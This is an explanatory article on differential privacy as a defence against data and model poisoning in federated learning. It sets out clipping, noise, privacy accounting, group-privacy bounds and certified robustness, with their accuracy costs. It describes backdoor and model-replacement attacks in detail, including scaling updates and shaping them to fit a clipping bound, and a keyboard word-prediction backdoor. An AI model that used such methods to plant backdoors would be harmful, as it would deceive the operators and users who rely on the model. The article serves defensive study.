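# Differential privacy as a defence against poisoning in federated learning, and its accuracy cost under data imbalance

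## What are federated learning, poisoning and differential privacy?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate owners, such as phone users or hospitals. Each owner trains a copy of the model locally and sends only the resulting change to a central server, which averages the changes. Since the server never receives the data, a malicious participant can send a change that damages the model or plants a hidden behaviour in it, which is called poisoning. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how far any one person's data can affect the result of a computation. It was developed to protect privacy, but researchers have also tried it against poisoning, because it limits an attacker's influence along with everyone else's. Limiting honest participants' influence makes the model less accurate, most of all when the data are imbalanced, meaning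 that some kinds of example are rare or some participants hold few examples.

### One round of federated averaging

The term "federated learning" and its standard algorithm come from *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016). The method was meant for phones, where the photos people take and the words they type make good training data but are often too private or too bulky to upload. By 2019 Google was using it in its Gboard phone keyboard and Apple in its QuickType keyboard, according to the survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019). The survey distinguishes two settings. The "cross-device" setting has a million devices or more, of which 50 to 5,000 take part at a time. In the "cross-silo" setting, between 2 and 100 organisations, such as hospitals or banks, train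 a model together, and most of them take part every time.

The participants are clients. Let N be their total number. Training runs for T rounds, and one round goes as follows.

1. The server picks K of the N clients at random and sends them the current model, which is a long list of numbers (its parameters), θ<sub>t</sub>.
2. Each selected client k makes a few training passes over its own n<sub>k</sub> examples. It uses stochastic gradient descent: it takes a small batch of examples, works out the direction in which the parameters should move to reduce the error on that batch (the gradient), takes a small step that way, and repeats.
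3. The client subtracts the model it received from the model it ended with and sends the difference, its update Δ<sub>k</sub>, to the server.
4. The server adds the weighted average of the updates to the model:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k$$

Here the sum runs over the K selected clients, and n is the total number of examples they hold. If three clients hold 600, 300 and 100 examples, their updates get weights of 60, 30 and 10 per cent. The updates are weighted this way because, if every client took part and made one gradient step on all its data, the average would equal the step a single computer would take on the pooled data. With several local steps the two are no longer exactly equal, but the clients need far fewer rounds of communication, which limits training on phones more than computation does.

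### Three kinds of imbalance

Suppose four hospitals hold 400 scans in total, 360 of healthy patients and 40 that show a disease. The table shows three ways the scans might be divided among the hospitals, with healthy scans listed first and scans that show the disease second.

| | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 | Hospital 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class imbalance alone | 90 + 10 | 90 + 10 | 90 + 10 | 90 + 10 |
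| With quantity imbalance | 252 + 28 | 72 + 8 | 18 + 2 | 18 + 2 |
| With label skew | 100 + 0 | 100 + 0 | 100 + 0 | 60 + 40 |

Class imbalance means that some classes are rare overall. Dividing the same 400 scans differently among the hospitals doesn't change it. Quantity imbalance means that some clients hold far fewer examples than others. In the second row, the first hospital's update has a weight of 0.7 and the last two have 0.05 each. Label skew means that clients hold different mixtures of classes. In the third row, the model can learn about the disease from only one hospital. Real data usually combine all three, along with differences that don't affect the labels, such as scanners of different makes. The literature often groups most of these under the term "non-IID", meaning that the clients' examples are not independent draws from one common distribution.

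Most experiments create label skew artificially from a standard dataset. McMahan and colleagues established this approach with MNIST, a collection of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. They sorted the images by digit, cut them into 200 blocks of 300 and gave each of 100 clients two blocks, so that most clients had only two digits. In their fastest configuration, with ten clients per round, the model took 173 rounds to reach 99 per cent accuracy, against 18 when they shuffled the images first. Imbalance does not always slow training. They trained another model on the lines of Shakespeare's plays with one client per speaking role, 1,146 in all, many with only a few lines. The model reached the target accuracy in 41 rounds with this uneven split, against 192 with an even, shuffled one, perhaps because a few roles had a lot of text to train on. Neither experiment involved attackers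 or added noise.

### Poisoning

An attacker who controls a client can tamper with its training data or with the update it sends. In data poisoning, the attacker changes the training examples and leaves the training program alone. For example, someone might type the same false phrase into a phone keyboard thousands of times. *A Survey on Federated Learning Poisoning Attacks and Defenses* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of compromised clients that relabel handwritten 1s as 7s. In model poisoning, the attacker changes the update itself, for instance by running a doctored copy of the keyboard app that sends whatever numbers the attacker likes. Model poisoning is at least as powerful as data poisoning, because the attacker can always send the update that bad data would have produced.

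A simple and effective form of model poisoning is model replacement. The attacker prepares a corrupted model θ* and sends

$$\Delta_{\text{attacker}} = \frac{n}{n_{\text{attacker}}}\,(\theta^* - \theta_t)$$

The factor in front cancels the weight the server applies to the attacker's update. If a round has 100 clients with equal amounts of data, the attacker multiplies the desired change by 100, the server divides it by 100, and the model changes by the full amount the attacker wanted. Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2022), in *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*, point out that this works best late in training, when honest clients' updates are small and interfere little with the attacker's.

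Attacks also differ in their aim. An untargeted attack lowers the model's overall accuracy, for example by making the keyboard suggest nonsense to everyone. A backdoor makes the model give an output of the attacker's choice on certain inputs and behave normally on the rest. A keyboard with a backdoor might work normally except that it always suggests the same bank after the words "the best bank is". Avent and colleagues describe an image classifier that labels green cars as birds. In one version, the attacker has to add a small mark to the picture to trigger the error, while in another, any green car triggers it.

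The operator can notice an untargeted attack by testing the model, because the attack lowers its accuracy. A backdoor may not lower accuracy, so experiments report two figures. Main-task accuracy is the model's accuracy on clean test data, and attack success rate is the share of the attacker's test inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. A good defence reduces the attack success rate without reducing main-task accuracy.

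How often attackers take part also matters. If m of the N clients are attackers and the server picks K clients at random each round, a round includes mK/N attackers on average. With a million phones, 1,000 picked per round and 100 attackers, that is about one attacker every ten rounds. A malicious hospital in a group of ten will probably take part in every round.

### What differential privacy guarantees

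Differential privacy is a property of a procedure, in this case the whole training process, and it compares what the procedure would do on two datasets. Take a dataset D and a neighbouring dataset D′ that differs from it by the addition or removal of one unit of data. A randomised procedure A satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set O of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[A(D) \in O] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D') \in O] + \delta$$

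One unit of data can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e<sup>ε</sup>, plus a small allowance δ. The condition must also hold with D and D′ swapped, so the unit can neither raise nor lower a probability by much. At ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.1. At ε = 1 it is about 2.7, so an outcome with a 1 per cent chance without someone's data has at most about a 2.7 per cent chance with it. At ε = 8 the factor is nearly 3,000, so the formal guarantee is weak, whatever protection the procedure gives in practice. Researchers normally set δ below one divided by the number of protected units.

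The bound holds for any data the extra unit might contain and any background knowledge an observer might have.

### Clipping, noise and the running total

An ordinary average offers no such guarantee, because one enormous update can drag it anywhere. The usual remedy has two parts, which McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*, built into federated averaging. The first is clipping. It treats each update as an arrow, measures its length ‖Δ<sub>k</sub>‖ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and shortens the arrow if it exceeds a clipping bound S:

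$$\text{clip}(\Delta_k) = \Delta_k \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{S}{\|\Delta_k\|}\right)$$

With S = 1, clipping shortens an update of length 4 to length 1 without changing its direction, and leaves an update of length 0.5 as it is. After clipping, adding or removing one client changes the sum of the updates by at most S.

The second part hides a change of that size under random noise. The server adds to every parameter of the sum an independent draw from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation zS, where z is the noise multiplier. With equal weights the round becomes

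$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \frac{1}{K}\left(\sum_k \text{clip}(\Delta_k) + \text{Gaussian noise of standard deviation } zS\right)$$

If clients were weighted in proportion to their data, a client with ten times the data could move the sum ten times as far, even after its update was clipped. McMahan and colleagues therefore let a client's weight grow with its data only up to a cap. They also had each client join a round independently with a fixed probability, which the privacy calculation relies on, so K is the expected number of clients. In one of their runs, K was 5,000 and S was 15, and the noise on each parameter of the average had a standard deviation of 0.003, which gives z = 1. Choosing S is a compromise, because a low bound distorts honest updates and a high one requires more noise.

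Every round uses the clients' data again, so the privacy loss accumulates. A crude total simply adds the losses, so T rounds at ε each give Tε. *Federated Learning with Differential Privacy* (Banse, Kreischer and Oliva i Jürgens, 2024) fixed a total ε in advance and divided it equally among 30 rounds. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi and colleagues, 2016) introduced the "moments accountant", which gives a much tighter total by tracking the whole distribution of the loss instead of its worst value in each step. With this method, the total grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, a result restated in *Lap2* (2026). Random sampling lowers the total further, since most clients sit out most rounds. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, lists several later accountants of the same family.

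For a million clients, with 1,000 drawn per round and z = 1, McMahan and colleagues calculated an ε of 1.17 after one round and 1.28 after a thousand. Adding up the ε of each round would have given 1,170. After a million rounds, ε was 8.13. Over the same number of rounds, it was 187 with 10,000 clients per round, and 1.95 with 1,000 clients per round and three times the noise.

A defender who cares only about poisoning can skip the privacy accounting and add less noise. Weak differential privacy usually means clipping plus too little noise to give a useful privacy guarantee, and its ε may be too high to be meaningful.

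Papers in this field use clashing letters for the same quantities, and K is the worst case.

| Symbol | Meaning | Letters for it elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| N | clients in total | K |
| K | clients per round | m, M, C̃ |
| m | attackers among the N clients | – |
| T | rounds | R |
| S | clipping bound | C |
| z | noise multiplier | σ |

*How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide, notes that some papers report σ, in the last row, before multiplying by the clipping bound and others after, so two equal values of σ can mean quite different amounts of noise.

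### What to protect, and where to add the noise

The definition leaves open what counts as one unit of data. Neighbouring datasets differ in a single training example, such as one scan, under record-level privacy, and in everything one client holds under client-level privacy. Client-level privacy is much stronger when clients hold many examples. For instance, a phone user may type the same password a dozen times, and hiding any one occurrence leaves the other eleven in the data. A record-level guarantee can be converted into a client-level one, but ε grows in proportion to the number of records, so a client with 300 examples and a record-level ε of 0.5 has a client-level ε of 150. Record-level and client-level values of ε therefore can't be compared directly.

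The second decision is where to add the noise. Each client can add it before sending its update, or it can be added once, to the sum of the updates. The two decisions are independent, so there are four combinations.

| | Client-side noise | Aggregation-level noise |
|---|---|---|
| Record-level privacy | Each client clips the gradient of every example and adds noise at every training step | Clients clip the gradient of every example, and the noise enters once, at the sum |
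| Client-level privacy | Each client clips its whole update and adds noise before sending it | The clipped updates go into a sum, and the noise enters once, at the sum |

The top-left procedure runs DP-SGD, the algorithm from *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, separately on each client. It must clip each example's gradient before averaging the batch, because clipping afterwards would not limit what any single example contributes. The bottom-right procedure is McMahan and colleagues' method, which the literature calls central differential privacy when a trusted server carries it out.

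Papers use the term "local differential privacy" inconsistently. In its strict sense, which Avent and colleagues use, a client's message must look nearly the same whatever that client's entire dataset contains. This is a very demanding client-level guarantee. Naseri and colleagues, like much of the federated literature, apply the term to DP-SGD run on each client, which protects single records. Readers therefore can't tell from the term alone whether a paper protects clients or single records.

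With client-side noise, nobody needs to trust the server. But when K clients each add independent noise, the sum contains √K times as much noise as if a trusted server had added noise of the same size once. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals to the server only the sum of the updates, makes it possible to avoid this extra noise without a trusted server. Each client adds a share of noise too small to protect its update alone, and together the shares equal the noise a trusted server would have added. This counts as aggregation-level noise because what matters is how much noise the sum contains.

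### From privacy tool to defence

Differential privacy became a candidate defence because the server in federated learning never receives the training data and so cannot screen it, but can limit how far any client moves the model. In their survey, Avent and colleagues observed that differential privacy defines privacy in terms of robustness to changes in the data. They also noted that clipping updates and adding noise to their sum was already a way to bound a malicious client's contribution, but judged the early experiments too narrow to show that it worked.

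## Why can clipping and noise weaken a poisoned update?

Clipping limits how far an attacker can move the model in one round. Noise makes a small movement hard to distinguish from random variation. A server can use either alone, and the experiments that varied them separately suggest that they stop different attackers.

### Clipping removes the attacker's multiplier

Model replacement works because the attacker scales up its update. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018), 100 clients trained an image classifier together, and one attacker took part in one round. The attacker trained a model that labelled certain cars as birds, multiplied its update by 100 and sent it. The shared model immediately made this mistake on almost all the attacker's test images, and its accuracy on the main task did not fall. When the attacker sent a poisoned update without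 scaling it, no backdoor appeared, because averaging cancelled most of its effect. Over repeated rounds, an attacker that controlled 1 per cent of the clients and scaled its updates did as well as one that controlled 20 per cent and only poisoned its data.

Clipping takes this advantage away. Each clipped update has length at most S, and the server divides their sum by K. Even if all m attackers take part in the same round, they can move the average by at most

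$$\frac{mS}{K}$$

The attackers reach this limit when their updates all have length S and point in the same direction. With K = 100 and S = 1, a single attacker who sends an update of length 100 moves the model by 1 without clipping. Clipping reduces this to 0.01, and a longer update would be clipped to the same length.

The formula gives the effect of the attackers' updates relative to sending nothing. The effect can be twice as large relative to what the same clients would have sent honestly, because an honest update could have had length S in the opposite direction. The formula also assumes that all clients' updates are weighted equally, since an attacker could otherwise gain influence by overstating how much data it holds.

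Clipping preserves an update's direction, so an attacker who knows the bound can look for the most harmful update that fits within it. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues tested such an attacker in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019). Their model learned to read digits handwritten by 3,383 people, with 30 clients per round, and the attacker wanted it to read certain people's 7s as 1s. The attacker trained its corrupted model so that the update, once multiplied by 30, would just fit within the bound.

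With one attacker in every round, a clipping bound of 5 let the attacker move the model by 0.17 per round, and the attack succeeded. A bound of 3 reduced the movement to 0.1, and the attack largely failed. The lower bound hardly changed main-task accuracy, because in most rounds 90 per cent of honest updates were already shorter than 2. *Beyond Traditional Threats* (2024), a paper on long-lasting backdoors, also reports that lowering the bound alone weakened the backdoor. Clipping can therefore work without noise, but a bound low enough to stop the attacker may also shorten honest updates.

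### Noise makes a small push hard to tell from chance

Once the server has divided the noisy sum by K, each parameter of the average carries noise of standard deviation zS/K. The same figure applies to any single direction in which the model can move. A direction here means a fixed combination of changes to many parameters, such as the combination that installs a backdoor. Independent Gaussian noise of equal size on every parameter is also of equal size in every direction. The useful comparison is therefore between the attackers' push and the noise along the direction of that push:

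$$\frac{\text{push}}{\text{noise}} = \frac{mS/K}{zS/K} = \frac{m}{z}$$

The clipping bound S and the number of clients cancel out of the ratio of the attackers' push to the noise. Lowering S slows the attackers down, but it shrinks the noise by the same factor, so only a larger noise multiplier z hides their push better.

With K = 100, S = 1, z = 1 and one attacker, the attacker's push and the standard deviation of the noise are both 0.01. The noise alone has a 50 per cent chance of moving the model towards the backdoor, and the attacker's push raises that chance to 84 per cent. The noise does not cancel the push, since it is as likely to add to it as to subtract from it. It protects the model only by making the result depend more on chance and less on the attacker, and differential privacy turns this idea into a formal guarantee.

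In a model with a million parameters, noise of 0.01 on each one has a total length of about 10, a thousand times the length of the attacker's push. Nearly all of this noise lies in directions that don't affect the backdoor, but it can still make the model less accurate.

### How often the attacker takes part

Over many rounds, an attacker can keep pushing in the same direction, and the pushes add up. The noise is independent from round to round and partly cancels itself, so its standard deviation grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. If one attacker takes part in r of T rounds, the comparison becomes

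$$\frac{\text{total push}}{\text{total noise}} = \frac{r\,S/K}{\sqrt{T}\,zS/K} = \frac{r}{z\sqrt{T}}$$

The table continues the example over 100 rounds. The last column gives the chance that the push and the noise together have moved the model towards the backdoor. Without an attacker, this chance would be 50 per cent.

| Rounds the attacker takes part in | Total push | Total noise | Chance of a movement towards the backdoor |
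|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 54% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 84% |
| 100 | 1.0 | 0.1 | almost 100% |

Clipping and noise hide the influence of an attacker who takes part in one round but barely affect one who takes part in every round. Over T rounds with noise multiplier z, the attacker's total push equals the accumulated noise when the attacker takes part in z√T rounds. With z = 1, that is 10 rounds out of 100 but only 100 out of 10,000, so longer training helps a persistent attacker.

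For a malicious hospital that takes part in all 100 rounds, the server would need z = 10 to make the noise as large as the push. If the server picks 1,000 phones per round from a million, a single compromised phone will take part on average once in 1,000 rounds, and its push will be about 3 per cent of the noise. The combined push depends on the total number of times that attackers who work together take part. If an attacker controls 100 of those phones, they will take part about 100 times in total, and their combined push will be about three times the noise.

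Sun and colleagues found that an attack was much less successful when the attacker took part in every tenth round instead of every round. They added no noise in this comparison, so noise cannot explain the difference. Honest clients probably undid the damage between attacks.

### Honest training pulls the model back

The example assumes that pushes add up, which isn't guaranteed in real training. The direction that installs a backdoor can change as the model changes. Also, if a push makes the model worse on honest clients' data, their next updates move it back, without the clients having to detect the attack.

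Suppose, for illustration, that honest training removes a tenth of any displacement in each round. The push from an attacker who takes part in every round then levels off at 0.1 instead of reaching 1.0, because at that point honest training removes 0.01 per round, as much as the attacker adds. The noise levels off at about 0.023, so the push is about four times the noise instead of ten times. An attacker who takes part only once adds a push of 0.01, which shrinks to about 0.001 after 20 rounds, so it matters mainly if it comes near the end of training.

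Backdoors fade in practice, even without clipping or noise. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' single-round attacks, the success rate started near 100 per cent and then gradually declined, at a speed that depended on the backdoor. A backdoor triggered by a striped wall behind a car outlasted one triggered by green cars, perhaps because green cars looked more like the honest clients' pictures. In a word-prediction model, backdoors with unusual trigger phrases lasted well. Most of that model's parameters represent individual words, and a client changes those parameters only for words that occur in its own data.

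The success rate also declined unevenly. In the image classifier, it dropped soon after the attack and then recovered for a while, which a model of steadily shrinking pushes does not predict.

An attacker can make a backdoor fade more slowly by training its corrupted model in small steps, which keeps that model close to the current shared model. By contrast, Liang and colleagues describe an attack in which the attacker must take part in every round because the backdoor otherwise fades. A clipped backdoor might fade faster because it starts out weaker, but the fading experiments used no clipping, so they did not test this.

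### Noise may damage the backdoor itself

Noise sometimes weakens an attack more than the push-against-noise argument can explain. When Sun and colleagues set the clipping bound to 5, clipping alone failed, but adding a little noise weakened the attack. The attacker could push by 0.17 per round. The paper gives the noise as 0.025, calling this the variance in one place and the standard deviation in another. Even if 0.025 is the variance, the standard deviation is only 0.16, about the same as one push. With an attacker in every round, the accumulated push should soon have been many times the noise. Noise also helped in experiments by Naseri and colleagues, where the attack success rate was 37 per cent with clipping alone and 16 per cent with weak differential privacy.

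One suggested explanation is that a backdoor depends on finely tuned parameters, which noise spread over the whole model disturbs. *FLAME* (2021), which proposes a defence against backdoors, similarly argues that the more noise the server adds during training, the less the model responds to poisoned examples. Its defence groups the updates by similarity, admits only some of them and clips those before adding noise, so the success of the whole procedure wouldn't show how much the noise contributes.

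*Beyond Traditional Threats* reports that increasing the noise alone lowered both the attack success rate and main-task accuracy. Noise can evidently damage a backdoor, but it is still a guess that backdoors are more fragile than the rest of what a model has learned.

### Clipping the gradient of each example

DP-SGD clips each example's gradient instead of a client's whole update. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (2026) describes it as the standard mechanism for record-level privacy in federated learning. Because of the clipping, a few strange examples have little influence on what a client's copy of the model learns. This can limit data poisoning, but an attacker who controls the training program can skip the clipping. The main tests of this idea used ordinary training on a single computer, without clients or a server.

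Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, observed that poisoned examples tend to produce longer gradients than clean ones, often pointing in a different direction. In one experiment, they laid pictures of coats over pictures of dresses, kept the label "dress" and trained a model on the result. The difference in length was greatest when the model had already learned from clean data, since clean examples then produced only small gradients. The term "gradient shaping" covers any defence that reduces these differences before the model learns from the gradients. They used DP-SGD for this, first with clipping alone and then with noise as well.

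The table gives their main results. Accuracy losses are relative to a model trained without poison or defence. The other percentages are the share of chosen test examples that the attacker got the model to misclassify.

| Attack and data | No defence | Clipping alone | Clipping and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random wrong labels, pictures of clothing | 2.8% of accuracy lost | 1.1% lost | Worse than clipping alone |
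| Thousands of copies of three images, pictures of clothing | 17.8% of accuracy lost | 21.7% lost, with S = 2 | About the same as no defence |
| One poisoned example, purchase records | 47% misclassified | 9% | 9%, with a much looser bound |
| One poisoned example, photographs | 50% misclassified | 21%, with 48% of accuracy lost | 21%, with 15% of accuracy lost |
| Several poisoned examples, purchase records | 100% misclassified | About 95% or more | 7%, with 75% of accuracy lost |

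Clipping worked well against a single poisoned example because the example's influence depended on its long gradient. In one set of runs on purchase records, the poisoned gradient was on average 7.5 times as long as the clean ones without the defence and 1.1 times as long with it. Noise helped here mainly by allowing a looser clipping bound, which preserved much more accuracy on the photographs.

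When the attacker used several poisoned examples, clipping alone hardly lowered the success rate, but the attacker needed more poisoned examples per success, from about one at the loosest clipping bound to more than five at the tightest. Hong and colleagues explain that a batch can contain several poisoned examples, whose clipped gradients add up. The bound mS/K applies here too, with examples in place of clients. Enough noise did stop the attack, but it also ruined the model. The gradients of clean examples shrink as a model learns, while the noise stays the same size, so late in training the noise drowns out what the model still has to learn.

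Thousands of copies of three images defeated both clipping and noise. There were too many poisoned examples for a limit on each one to matter. Hong and colleagues consider this attack unrealistic, and it worked on a simple linear model that fitted the copies before the real pictures.

### Why private training underfits odd examples

*Robust Anomaly Detection and Backdoor Attack Detection Via Differential Privacy* (Du, Jia and Song, 2019) studies the same effect as a way to detect outliers. It defines an outlier as an example on which even the best possible model has a much higher error than on ordinary data, such as a picture of a 3 labelled as a 4. If a private training procedure can't depend much on any one example, the model should fail to learn the outliers, and its high error on them should make them detectable.

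Their theorem puts a lower limit on the difference between a private model's average error on an outlier and on ordinary data. With errors scaled to lie between 0 and 1, it holds with probability at least 1 − γ:

$$\text{difference} \ge G - 2\left(\xi + (e^{\varepsilon} - 1 + \delta)\sqrt{\frac{n}{2}\ln\frac{2}{\gamma}} + e^{c\varepsilon} - 1 + c\,e^{c\varepsilon}\delta\right)$$

Here G is the smallest difference that would make an example an outlier for the best possible model, n is the number of ordinary training examples, c is the number of outliers among the training data, and ξ measures how far private training falls short of the best model. A smaller ε means more noise, which interferes with learning and so increases ξ, but it also reduces the other terms in the brackets. An intermediate amount of noise is therefore best, and because c multiplies ε, that amount increases with the number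 of outliers.

The theorem gives a reason to expect the effect but guarantees little in practice. G cannot exceed 1, so the limit is useful only if the terms in the brackets add up to less than 0.5. With 60,000 examples and 95 per cent confidence, the square-root term alone exceeds 0.5 unless ε is below about 0.0015, which is far stricter than the values used in ordinary private training.

In the experiments, whether noise helped depended on the task. Du and colleagues mixed pictures of letters into a set of handwritten digits and trained a network to compress and reconstruct the pictures. They tried to pick out the letters by their high reconstruction error and scored the result out of 100. When letters made up a tenth of the data, the score was 72 without the defence, 78 with clipping alone and 97 with clipping and noise at z = 10. When only one picture in a thousand was a letter, the score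 was nearly perfect without any defence, and the same noise reduced it to 90.

In a backdoor experiment by Du and colleagues, clipping provided almost all of the protection. They reversed four pixels in the corner of some images of digits and labelled each image as the next digit up. With 1 per cent of the training images poisoned, clipping alone cut the attack success rate from 97 to 0.35 per cent, while main-task accuracy fell from 99 to 98 per cent. The result was similar with 5 per cent poisoned, and adding noise made little further difference.

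At 5 per cent poisoning, each batch held about ten poisoned pictures, and clipping still stopped the pixel backdoor. In the tests on purchase records, several poisoned examples had been enough to defeat clipping. This may be because the attack on purchase records had to change the model's answer for only one chosen record, using poisoned examples built to resemble it, while the backdoor had to override the correct answer for every kind of digit. Neither experiment tested this explanation.

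Du and colleagues also connect their result to the finding that private training reduces accuracy more for under-represented groups, because clipping and noise affect a rare honest example in the same way as a poisoned one.

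## What resistance to poisoning can be proved?

Differential privacy bounds the effect of adding one unit of data, whatever that unit contains, even if it is an attacker's poisoned update. A privacy guarantee is therefore also a guarantee against poisoning, including attacks not yet invented. Its strength depends mainly on ε and on how many units the attacker controls.

### From one attacker to several

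Suppose an attacker controls k units, which means k training examples under record-level privacy and k clients under client-level privacy. Starting from the clean dataset D<sub>0</sub>, change one unit at a time to get D<sub>1</sub>, D<sub>2</sub> and so on up to the poisoned dataset D<sub>k</sub>. With δ = 0, each step can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most e<sup>ε</sup>, so for any set O of outcomes

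$$\Pr[A(D_k) \in O] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[A(D_{k-1}) \in O] \;\le\; \dots \;\le\; e^{k\varepsilon}\Pr[A(D_0) \in O]$$

This property is called group privacy. At ε = 0.5, the factor e<sup>kε</sup> is about 2.7 for two units and about 148 for ten. Suppose that training on clean data has a 0.1 per cent chance of producing a model that labels green cars as birds. Two attackers can raise that chance to at most 0.27 per cent, and ten can raise it to at most 15 per cent. With 14 attackers the bound exceeds 100 per cent, so it no longer guarantees anything.

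If δ is not zero, every step also adds δ, and the later steps multiply what the earlier ones added. The total allowance is

$$\delta\left(1 + e^{\varepsilon} + \dots + e^{(k-1)\varepsilon}\right) = \delta\,\frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}$$

For ε = 0.5 and k = 10, the δ term comes to 227δ. At δ = 0.00001, it adds 0.2 percentage points to the bound. With 200 clients, δ = 0.0029 is still below one divided by the number of clients, but it adds 66 points. The δ term also allows for outcomes that clean training would never produce, which the factor e<sup>kε</sup> alone would rule out.

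The number of changes an attacker makes depends on how neighbouring datasets are defined. If neighbours differ by the addition or removal of a client, an attacker who takes over an honest client makes two changes, a removal and an addition. Other definitions count a replacement as one change but require more noise for the same ε.

### A limit on the attacker's average success

Group privacy limits the probability of each outcome. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, used this to derive a limit on how well an attack can work on average. They studied training on one dataset, without clients. Their attacker knows all the data and the training algorithm, but not the random noise the algorithm will draw. The attacker can alter, add or delete up to k training examples.

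They gave each trained model a cost, which is low when the model does what the attacker wants. For a backdoor, the cost could be the model's error when judged against the attacker's chosen labels. Let J(D) be the average cost over the random noise when the data are clean, and J(D′) the average after the attacker has changed k examples. If the cost is never negative and δ = 0, then

$$J(D') \ge e^{-k\varepsilon} J(D)$$

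The proof uses the fact that the average of a non-negative quantity depends only on its probabilities of exceeding each possible threshold. Under group privacy, the attacker can lower each of these probabilities by a factor of at most e<sup>kε</sup>, and so can lower the average by at most the same factor. The same argument shows that an attacker who simply wants the model to make mistakes can raise the average error by a factor of at most e<sup>kε</sup>.

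To divide the cost by τ, the attacker must change at least (ln τ)/ε examples. A tenfold reduction therefore takes at least 24 examples at ε = 0.1 and at least three at ε = 1. The guarantee weakens quickly because each additional poisoned example lowers the limit by the same factor.

When δ is positive, the result holds only if the cost has a maximum, and enough poisoned examples can reduce the limit to zero. At ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, 23 examples are enough, even if the cost starts at its maximum. When δ = 0, the limit never reaches zero.

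Ma and colleagues also built attacks to see how close a real attacker could get to the limit. In a test with 317 points on a plane and ε = 0.1, changing ten points made little difference, and changing all of them caused roughly three times as much error as changing ten. In another test, the attacker tried to get a poor wine rated highly by a model that predicts red wine quality. At ε = 1, changing the data for 100 of the 1,598 wines reduced the attacker's cost substantially. The theorem provides no protection in that case, because it allows the cost to fall by a factor of e<sup>100</sup>.

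The attacks generally achieved much less than the theorem allows. This could mean that private training resists poisoning better than the proof shows, since the proof uses only the training algorithm's ε and δ. It could also mean that better attacks exist.

### Certifying a prediction

A certificate is a proof that no attack within stated limits can change the model's answer to a particular input. Xie, Li and colleagues (2022) derived such certificates for federated learning in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*. They assume that attackers fully control k clients and can send any update, but can't interfere with the server, which clips the updates and adds the noise.

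A classifier gives each class a confidence between 0 and 1. Private training is random, so these confidences vary from one training run to the next. The certified prediction is the class with the highest average confidence over all possible runs on clean data. Let F<sub>A</sub> be that average, and F<sub>B</sub> the average for the runner-up.

With δ = 0, k attackers can at worst divide F<sub>A</sub> by e<sup>kε</sup> and multiply F<sub>B</sub> by e<sup>kε</sup>. The leading class stays ahead as long as F<sub>A</sub> is more than e<sup>2kε</sup> times F<sub>B</sub>. Solving for k and allowing for δ gives the number of attackers that the prediction can tolerate, which must be smaller than

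$$k_{\max} = \frac{1}{2\varepsilon}\,\ln\frac{F_A\,(e^{\varepsilon}-1)+\delta}{F_B\,(e^{\varepsilon}-1)+\delta}$$

With ε = 0.63, δ = 0.0029 and average confidences of 0.9 and 0.1, the formula gives 1.7, so the prediction tolerates one attacker. Confidences of 0.99 and 0.01 give 3.4, so it tolerates three. Complete confidence gives only 4.5, or four attackers, because δ stays in the denominator when F<sub>B</sub> is zero.

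Reducing ε lets the model tolerate more attackers at a given level of confidence, but the extra noise makes the model less confident. The table shows both effects for a model that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, trained by 200 clients in three rounds. Xie and colleagues measured the accuracies without attackers, and the last column is calculated from the formula.

| ε | Accuracy | Attackers tolerated at complete confidence |
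|---|---|---|
| 6.93 | 99.7% | 0 |
| 1.85 | 99.6% | 2 |
| 0.87 | 98.9% | 3 |
| 0.63 | 97.4% | 4 |
| 0.42 | 89.2% | 6 |
| 0.28 | 72.8% | 8 |

In the experiments, the largest certified number was about four, at ε = 0.63, although the paper also mentions about five at ε near 0.4. At lower ε, the model's predictions were no longer confident enough for the stricter guarantee to help.

### Certified numbers on harder tasks

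Handwritten 0s and 1s are among the easiest images to tell apart. Xie and colleagues also tested photographs of aeroplanes and birds from CIFAR-10, a standard image collection, and Twitter posts from Sentiment140, which the model had to classify as positive or negative. For the photographs, they started with a model already trained without differential privacy on a similar collection.

| Task | Clients | Accuracy without noise | ε that certified the most attackers | Accuracy at about that ε |
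|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 0s and 1s | 200 | 99.7% | 0.63 | 97% |
| Aeroplanes and birds | 200 | 81.9% | 0.15 | 64% |
| Positive and negative posts | 805 | 64.3% | 0.22 | 55% |

On the photographs and the posts, the most robust model was not much more accurate than random guessing between two classes. The best ε for certifying resistance to two attackers on the photographs was 0.24, which gave 73 per cent accuracy.

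Such results give the largest number of attackers that any test image tolerates, and most images tolerate fewer. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and that tolerate a given number of attackers. In a separate comparison on the aeroplanes and birds, Xie and colleagues averaged the confidences of 100 trained models.

| ε | Accuracy without attackers | Certified against 2 | Against 3 | Against 5 |
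|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.77 | 88% | 18% | 1% | 0% |
| 0.65 | 87% | 28% | 4% | 0% |
| 0.53 | 86% | 38% | 11% | 0% |
| 0.32 | 85% | 49% | 22% | 0.4% |

In the same comparison, measured accuracy stayed above 82 per cent even when ten attackers used the strongest of four attacks, although the certificates stopped providing any guarantee at well under ten attackers.

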